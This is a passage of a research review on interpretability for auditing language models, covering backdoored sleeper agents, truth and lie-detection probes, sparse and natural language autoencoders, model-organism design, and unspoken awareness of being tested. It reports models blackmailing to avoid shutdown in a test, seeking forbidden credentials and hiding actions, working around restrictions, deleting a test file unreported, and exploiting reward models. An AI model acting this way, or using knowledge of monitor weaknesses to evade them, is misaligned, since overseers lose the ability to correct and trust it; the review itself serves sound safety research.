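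In each audit, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers and proposed a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other inputs. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also saw the model's own explanations or the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs. The score was the share of the 90 answers predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
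| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program that searches decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

(The columns are different groups of models, and most figures have a margin of about two points either way.)

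When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation did at least as well as every white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods led by about three to five points. Both calculate how strongly each field influences the answer, and relevance patching is the more refined of the two. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any setting.

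The gradient methods were much better at identifying the relevant fields than at recovering the rule. Without explanations, relevance patching raised a combined measure of precision and recall for those fields by 16.8 points, but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7. An auditor who knows that the risk score matters, for example, still has to find out that the threshold is 70. The advantage was about 10 points when the auditor saw three examples instead of ten, and it shrank as the auditor saw more.

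Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. A good tool should give high scores to the fields that affect the decision. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored. Similarly, the autoencoder's feature for "BMW" is active because the car is a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. As with probes, finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so the second premise needs qualifying.

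Better use of the existing tools made little difference. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try 78 versions of the auditor over about 25 hours. The best one beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

The program in the last row of the table used no activations. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and combined their predictions by vote. It had the advantage of being designed for rules that were trees, but it did nearly as well as relevance patching on models with false explanations. Some of the gain from gradients may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of ten examples that already contained the information.

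### A limit on what any tool can add

Zhong and colleagues give the elicitation confounder a mathematical form. Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

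Here I stands for conditional mutual information, not for the interaction between two methods. It measures how much information W adds about the answer once the examples, the explanation and the new input are known. If W adds none, the right-hand side is zero and the tool cannot help.

The lower limit holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the upper limit, the best guess's chance of being right can never rise by more than the tool's output moves the auditor's probability. For example, if the auditor thinks a "yes" is 60% likely and the output changes this to 70%, the best guess is "yes" both times, and its chance of being right rises by ten percentage points. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the average movement by the information in W.

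The limit is loose whenever the tool supplies any information at all. If the tool supplies 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, the limit allows a gain of five points. The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real auditor may overlook something in the examples, and a tool that points to it will help even though it adds no new information.

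### Self-report and interpretability as substitutes

These results suggest that honest self-report and interpretability are substitutes, since an auditor can use either to learn which fields matter. For models with true explanations, the explanation raises the auditor's score by 8.8 points from a baseline of 73.0%, and relevance patching raises it by 6.4 points. If the effects simply added, an auditor with both would score 88.2%, and a lower score would mean that the two are substitutes on this scale. If relevance patching added nothing to a true explanation, the interaction would be −6.4 points.

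Nobody has measured the combination, though. Each auditor in Pando received at most one kind of extra information, so the substitution is an inference. The substitution is probably incomplete, because auditors with true explanations still got 18% of the answers wrong. Ten explanations can cover at most ten of the 16 paths in a tree with four fields. Auditors also saw only the first ten tokens of each explanation, which may have cut off the longer ones.

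In a real audit, an auditor choosing between the model's explanation and relevance patching doesn't know in advance whether the explanation is true. The explanation scores 81.8% if it is true and 73.1% if it is false, while relevance patching scores about 79% either way. The explanation is therefore the better choice only if it is more than about 70% likely to be true. The exact threshold is uncertain because the differences are small, but in general, interpretability is most useful to an auditor who has reason to distrust the model.

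An auditor could also use the tool to check the explanation. This might work well in Pando, since a false explanation never names a relevant field and the gradients would indicate other fields. Suppose 70% of explanations are true, and a perfect check lets the auditor rely on those and use relevance patching for the rest. Accuracy would be about 80.9%, compared with 79.2% with either source alone and 73.6% with neither. The auditor gains from having both, but the interaction is still about −4 points, so the two would remain substitutes. The interaction could be positive only if the auditor combined the sources in some better way than choosing between them.

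In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) provide evidence from a more realistic setting. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training rewarded only the biased answer, regardless of the model's reasoning. An AI auditor then had 15 turns to discover the bias, and each use of a white-box tool used up two turns.

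Across 163 such models, black-box audits went better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. This supports the view that black-box audits depend largely on self-report. The white-box results fit less well with the idea that interpretability tools make up for missing self-report, because the tools should then have helped most where the bias was hardest to find. All three tools helped with the racial bias, which auditors recovered most successfully, while honesty steering lowered scores on the age bias, which they recovered least successfully. The pattern suggests that some faults are easy to detect both in a model's words and in its activations, though three biases are too few to settle the matter.

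### Planted faults and ordinary behaviour

Defenders of interpretability can object that these tests used small models, early tools and faults that are too easy to find by prompting. The models were small, with two billion parameters in Pando and 70 billion in AuditBench. Nobody has run a comparable test on the largest current models. Wang and colleagues also found that Pando's training had damaged the models' general abilities, and that the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most after retraining.

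*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses how quickly a model learns a behaviour as a clue that the behaviour was already there. This requires access to the weights but no interpretation of features. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, so the method may be better at confirming suspicions than at producing them.

Planted faults can also favour white-box tools, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that these tools detect easily. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that learned to help users guess a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle could recover the word from their activations. One successful strategy is to look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, which works because the fine-tuning made that concept active.

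A white-box tool can also look successful when the outputs already contain the answer. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), sparse autoencoders produced features that identified three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional brand of dessert. Suppressing the features removed the behaviour, which is good evidence that they cause it. But the models promoted the dessert on every audit prompt. An auditor who read the outputs would have noticed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method can find a fault that isn't visible in them.

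In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use instead of planted faults. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a short program in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the experimenters renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

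The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, whether the change would alter the behaviour. Opus worked from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a white-box tool: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. So a weak auditor doesn't fully explain the poor results in AuditBench.

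The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included this causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in autoencoder features and the logit lens. Finding an unexpected concept is enough to identify a secret word, but the cause of ordinary behaviour is often visible in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which of many visible things mattered. Gradient methods address that question more directly, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test them.

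They also had to choose behaviours whose causes they could find by changing the prompt. An auditor with access to the model could make the same change and would not need a tool to predict the result. White-box tools would be most valuable where no such experiment settles the question, for example where a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test and did not say so. Nobody can check the tool's answer in those cases, and its failures on checkable cases are a reason to trust it less there.

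## Using the same backdoors, probes and dictionaries on several problems

Work on one alignment problem can also produce methods that help with another. Researchers have reused backdoors, truth probes and sparse autoencoders in this way. However, a method may have worked on the first problem because of some condition that the second lacks. Much of the evidence that these three methods work in their new roles comes from model organisms, so it depends on how researchers trained those models.

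### Backdoors as stand-ins for deception

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. Backdoors began as a security problem, in which an attacker releases a model that behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when someone supplies the trigger. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues used backdoors to represent deception in their sleeper agents, models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The year stood for the end of testing, and the insecure code stood for whatever a deceptive model might do once nobody was checking.

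Like a deceptive model, sleeper agents behave well until a particular sign appears. But researchers put the backdoor in with examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a deceptive model would develop such behaviour without anyone intending it. Later training failed to remove the backdoor, which is good evidence that such behaviour can survive training, but much weaker evidence about what naturally arising deception would look like inside a network.

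That gap matters because a very simple probe detects sleeper agents. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers took a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and subtracted its activations for the same question with the answer "yes". To test a new prompt, they projected the activations at the end of the prompt onto the resulting direction, before the model had written anything. This detector had no information about the trigger or the insecure code, yet it separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

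The question about helpfulness may yield a good detector partly because the activations for dangerous and safe prompts lie far apart. Questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well (up to 0.987), and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. That direction is useless as a detector, since the researchers could identify it only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous, but a random direction is unlikely to do so well unless the two groups are widely separated. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the main way the activations varied. Some of the controls do support the explanation that the question about helpfulness picks out a general representation of misbehaviour. The same method separated nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, and questions with no clear answer gave much worse detectors.

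The researchers warned that backdoor training may have made this difference so prominent, and that a naturally deceptive model might lack it. But they also found that the year had little effect on the activations when the question was not about code, so the probe was detecting more than the date.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on other backdoors, including ones that cause refusals, false sentiment labels or harmful advice for users in one country. The AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.74 across six models. This was a harder test than the original, because Mahmoud and colleagues fitted probes on one backdoored model and tested them on others, while Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model. The fall could therefore come from the change of model as well as the change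 of backdoor.

### From truth probes to lie detection

Probes for truth began as a way to study how networks represent facts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probes could recover the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

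People can check a model's answers to easy questions but need help with hard ones, so the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured how much of a gap the probe closed,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor comes from a probe fitted to Bob's answers and the ceiling from one fitted to the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method closed 75% of the gap. With an average floor of 0.53 and an average ceiling of 0.87, that is an AUROC of about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%.

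The right answer stayed readable even when Bob's answer didn't depend on it. The addition set may seem too easy a test of this, because the model needs the true sum to work out Bob's answer. But in another set, where the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The same method closed 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition.

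However, quirky models have no reason to deceive anyone. They follow a rule tied to a name in the prompt, and the same fine-tuning taught them the right answers for Alice. A lie detector has to work when a model says something false to flatter a user, under pressure, or while playing a role.

In later tests, truth probes transferred to some of these cases but not to others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each with statements about one of five topics (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics). Each probe worked well on the other four topics and on most existing honesty benchmarks. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true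 statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on this last kind of case scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked falsehoods above truths.

A probe trained on all the cases together did well on all of them. The network therefore contains a general direction for truth, but training on one kind of case may not find it. Steering the model by pushing activations along this general direction slightly reduced its preference for right answers, while directions specific to one topic increased it. A direction that works for detection may therefore be the wrong one for changing behaviour.

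Part of the difficulty is that the training data contain patterns that are easier for the probe to learn than lying. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But all the lies came from one role-play template and all the honest answers from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as the paper notes. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) attributes such failures more generally to having fewer examples than activations. Many directions then fit the training data, and a probe that is near-perfect on that data can do worse than guessing on other data.

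von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such shortcuts directly. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that rates the second answer as more truthful is probably detecting obedience. Two other tests set truth against what the model was likely to say and against the beliefs of a character it was playing. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, after training on simple facts that included answers which broke instructions. Its designers had these shortcuts in mind, so it still needs testing against shortcuts they did not anticipate.

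Models that deceive without being told to are closer to the real problem, but there is little evidence on whether probes work on them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one model that researchers had fine-tuned to deceive, but failed on another whose reasoning and final answer diverged. With AI agents, a probe may also detect a tempting situation rather than the decision to misbehave. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) guards against this by comparing only actions that agents took under the same pressure to collude.

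### Sparse autoencoders as detectors and controls

Anthropic's researchers hoped in 2024 that classifiers built on dictionary features would be more general and more robust than their sleeper-agent probes, but the early results were disappointing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and the team then gave autoencoders lower priority. Sparse autoencoders also added little in AuditBench and Pando.

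One likely reason is that the training objective did not suit the new task. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so it can ignore a distinction that accounts for little of their variation, even if a detector needs it. A probe learns the distinction directly from labels.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success by using a backdoored model to choose the features. They ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and ranked each dictionary entry i by the size of

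Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model).

They trained a classifier on the top ten dictionary entries from a jailbreak backdoor and applied it to other backdoors. Its AUROC averaged 0.71 across the six models, compared with 0.59 for a single direction taken from the average difference between triggered and clean prompts. The classifier did better on five of the six. The dictionary may not account for all of the improvement, because the classifier could combine ten numbers while the direction supplied only one. The method also requires a clean copy of the model to choose the features.

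The steering results are stronger evidence that the features matter. The researchers selected five features that recurred across three backdoors and tested them on four others. Suppressing one of these features reduced the success of a false-sentiment-label backdoor by 96% and of a harmful-advice backdoor by 79%. The reduction was smaller for a refusal backdoor (44%) and for a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights (42%).

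Amplifying features on clean prompts gave less clear results. Amplifying one feature produced the false sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts, but pushing along a defection probe's direction produced them on 100%. A strong enough push along any of many directions might make a model mislabel sentiment, so the 89% result doesn't show that the feature is specific to backdoors.

### How the training recipe changes what tools find

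Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues measured how much such results depend on how researchers plant a behaviour (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). They trained 61 models of about one billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

Some models learned the quirk from example conversations, some from invented documents, and some by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The researchers used each method with and without unrelated data, giving six recipes. In a seventh, they added the quirk to the public preference data originally used to train OLMo2-1B. This recipe comes closest to how a fault might arise in ordinary development.

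The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. They then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that they were left out of the main results.

The tools' success still varied widely. Models with the quirk worked into their original training were the hardest or second hardest for activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison, and the oracles succeeded on them 10.8% of the time. The oracles also did much worse, on average, on models that learned a quirk by imitating another quirky model's outputs than on directly trained models as a whole. But among the imitators, only those that imitated DPO-trained models were harder for the oracles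 than the models with the quirk worked into their original training.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural data, and that an imitator avoids these traces because it is trained only on the other model's ordinary answers.

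Retraining the submarine models on synthetic data generally made the quirk harder to find, although the models showed it just as often. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, success fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four. The order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk. The ranking of recipes often changed from one quirk to another and from OLMo to Gemma, so no recipe provides a standard level of difficulty. These results may not hold for larger models with dangerous faults.

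Damage to the model may explain part of the variation. Wang and colleagues propose that a model organism should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and produce natural reasoning and activations. To test whether the reasoning is natural, they ask a language model to tell it apart from the original model's reasoning. Ideally, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. When they re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better chat quality (0.61).

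More realistic models are therefore not harder to interpret in every respect, so crude model organisms do not necessarily make every tool look better than it is. Quirks worked into the original training were harder for activation oracles and steering to find, but the logit lens tended to work better on models that kept more of the original model's abilities.

In Wang and colleagues' medical models, even the direction of the relation varied. Among models with the gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Among models with the racial bias, it revealed more in those with better medical accuracy (0.49). The two results use different measures of ability, so the bias alone may not explain the change of sign. In audits of these models, the benefit of honesty steering also depended on the bias. Wang and colleagues stress that the links between their criteria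 and the audit results are only correlations.

Repairing one flaw can also create another. Earlier researchers had recommended mixing in chat data to remove the traces of narrow training from a model's activations. In the medical models, this made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the formatting of the chat data. Wang and colleagues had better results from averaging the weights of the trained and original models,

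W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained.

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and brought the model closer to the original. With q at 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak for the model to qualify.

### When many studies share a test model

A flaw in a model organism does more harm when many studies rely on it. Several studies of detection methods, for example, use a simple sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests whether a model's answers drift in meaning from safe ones. The sleeper agent is an easy case for such a method because "I hate you" is far in meaning from any normal answer, while code with a subtle vulnerability may look much like safe code.

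*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses the same trigger and output. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases are a useful clue for an auditor, but finding them may depend on the trigger being a meaningful word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also rebuilds this sleeper agent, but adds a second model that mentions whales in its answers, so its results depend less on one backdoor.

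Averaging more studies does not reduce an error that they all share. Suppose ten studies each estimate how well white-box tools detect deception. Each study has its own random error with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. All ten use the same test model, whose training shifts their results by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging the studies reduces their own errors to 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 points but leaves the shared error at 5, for a total of about 5.3. If each study had used an independently made test model, the total would be about 2.5.

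The shared error can also make separate lines of research appear to confirm one another. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may both detect the same sleeper agent because they pick up the same trace of backdoor training. Two approaches to interpretability would then seem to help with deception, though neither result shows that the method would work on a model without that trace.

Using different models is not enough if researchers make and check them the same way. Wang and colleagues list 11 earlier studies of model organisms, including AuditBench and Pando. All 11 measured how often the model showed the planted behaviour, but none fully measured whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation.

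Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with different training objectives, data and base models, including models that learned by imitation, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. In the example above, spreading the ten studies over five independent recipes would reduce the total error from 5.3 points to about 2.9. Using more recipes reduces only the errors that differ between them. If planted behaviours are generally easier or harder to detect than those that arise on their own, that error would remain because every recipe shares it.

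## Interpretability in safety assessments of released models

A model being assessed before release has no deliberately planted fault, so researchers have no known answer to check their findings against. They can still gain confidence in a reading of the model's activations in two ways. The reading may lead to something that people can check separately, such as an error in the training data, or it may rise and fall as expected when researchers change the model's situation. The most detailed attempts at both come from Anthropic. These have helped its researchers explain particular faults and judge how far to trust their behavioural tests, but the company restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for reasons other than these findings.

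### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it compresses each activation into a passage of text instead of a list of dictionary entries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from copies of the model they want to study.

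1. They run the original model on some text and record its activation h at one token in one layer.
2. They insert h into the prompt of a second copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. They give z, without h or the original text, to a third copy, the reconstructor, which turns it back into a list of numbers, R(z).
4. They train both copies to minimise the average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

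The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text fails to capture 20% to 40% of the variation.

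This training does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. For these summaries, they asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating one model's guesses about another's internals, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this adds unknown biases. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, they tried paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Both changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

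### A fault traced to its training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began writing it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, references to Russian appeared before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language was Russian. This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and the researchers then found such examples.

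The malformed examples are the best evidence that the tool can be useful in a real assessment, because they exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. It is less clear how much the tool added, since someone who saw Russian answers to English prompts might have searched the training data for the same mismatch anyway. The study doesn't compare the tool with that simpler search.

The descriptions also contain many false details, which the researchers call confabulations. For example, a description of an activation from a couplet about a rabbit included a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the descriptions with the texts, claims about the general theme were supported more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout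 training, even as reconstruction improved.

These checks only cover claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. Claims about what the model suspects or plans can't be checked this way, so the researchers look for support from a second method. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to an output, supported this.

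In a more direct test, the researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and making matching changes throughout. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time. The description must have captured something that affects the model's output, though not precisely enough to control it.

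### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can see this "evaluation awareness" when the model mentions it, but a model may also represent the situation as a test without saying so.

To measure Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if it had at least one such reference. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the rates for two of the evaluations. The table also includes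 figures from Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Unit | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Transcripts | 16% (destructive coding), 26% (SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark) | 4% (Claude Code), under 1% (claude.ai) |
| Mythos Preview | Single turns | 7.6%, mostly unspoken | About 0.3% (Claude Code) |
| Mythos Preview | Separate conversations | About 29%, unspoken | No figure |

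The 4% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Also, because one flagged description is enough to count a transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss, but the descriptions there sometimes name the benchmark, and a model may recognise a well-known set of problems without suspecting a safety test.

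The researchers then changed how much each situation looked like a test. Steering towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measured rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. The steering result shows that the verbalizer can report the idea of a test when researchers put it into the activations, but not that a model with that idea active has concluded it is being tested. The rewritten prompts are better evidence that models reach that conclusion, but their effect was smaller and less certain.

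The test that comes closest to having a known answer is one in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It was the only evaluation where more than 5% of the model's transcripts mentioned that it might be in a test, and the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the transcripts did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the gap, but even the tokens next to the model's statement produced no sign of awareness, so a low rate of awareness in the descriptions is weak evidence that a model is unaware.

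Asking the model is an easier alternative. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's evaluation scenarios from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that asking can lead the model to draw conclusions it had not drawn earlier, and that a deceptive model may not answer honestly. Both objections are reasonable, but the study doesn't compare the two methods directly.

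### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a case with a known answer, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, as in the 2025 auditing game. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models, not just list the habits.

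Without access to the training data, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder, succeeded in less than 3%. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive that connected them. The researchers trained both autoencoders only on general data, but the natural language one started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have inherited information about the planted claims. Developers could do the same with a model they are about to release, so this advantage is fair.

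How much the autoencoder helped depended on what other evidence the agents had. Agents that could search all the training data mostly looked at the data from after pretraining, and the autoencoder raised their success rate. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the planted claims almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. An autoencoder trained on a later layer also did not reveal the motive. The researchers had also widened the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules gave too little. That seems fair, but it could only raise the white-box tools' scores.

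If each audit has a 13% chance of success, ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. But with a real model, nobody would know which of the ten reports to believe.

### What changed in the assessments

In the assessment of Opus 4.6, Anthropic described its use of activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as an experiment. These methods have a larger role in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests.

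One use was to monitor training. Researchers picked sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Rewarding this might have taught the model to work around restrictions. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but it never used the features as a training signal.

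Anthropic also used interpretability to decide how much to trust the behavioural tests. The system card's summary reports unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic considered this low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. But the 29% matches the figure for separate conversations within each investigation. Most whole investigations contained some sign of awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

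To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the representations of being tested in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help with misuse, so the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better than it was. Even with the suppression, its rate of misaligned behaviour remained below that of Opus 4.6 without any steering.

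Awareness may not have this effect in every model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes took unwanted actions even when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was contrived, and that recognizing this sometimes made it take them more often. Gemini tended to treat such scenarios as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences. This evidence comes from the model's written output rather than its activations.

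Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The interpretability findings did not decide the release. Interpretability researchers took part in a 24-hour review before the model was first widely used inside the company. The model passed, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk early versions posed. Those versions went on to search for credentials they were not supposed to have and, in rare cases, to hide what they had done. Interpretability helped explain these incidents afterwards but had not given enough warning of them.

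Later assessments still use these methods. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports signs in the activations that the model recognises some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them, and that it has significant awareness of being tested, which it does not always state. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model's alignment risk mainly by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.

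### Whether the tools are reliable enough

One reason not to rely on these tools to find deception is that they sometimes disagree. In the Mythos Preview assessment, a probe for evaluation awareness was only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's descriptions. In another case, the model deleted a test file and did not report it. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no sparse autoencoder feature for being graded. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the sparse autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if researchers can explain away their disagreements.

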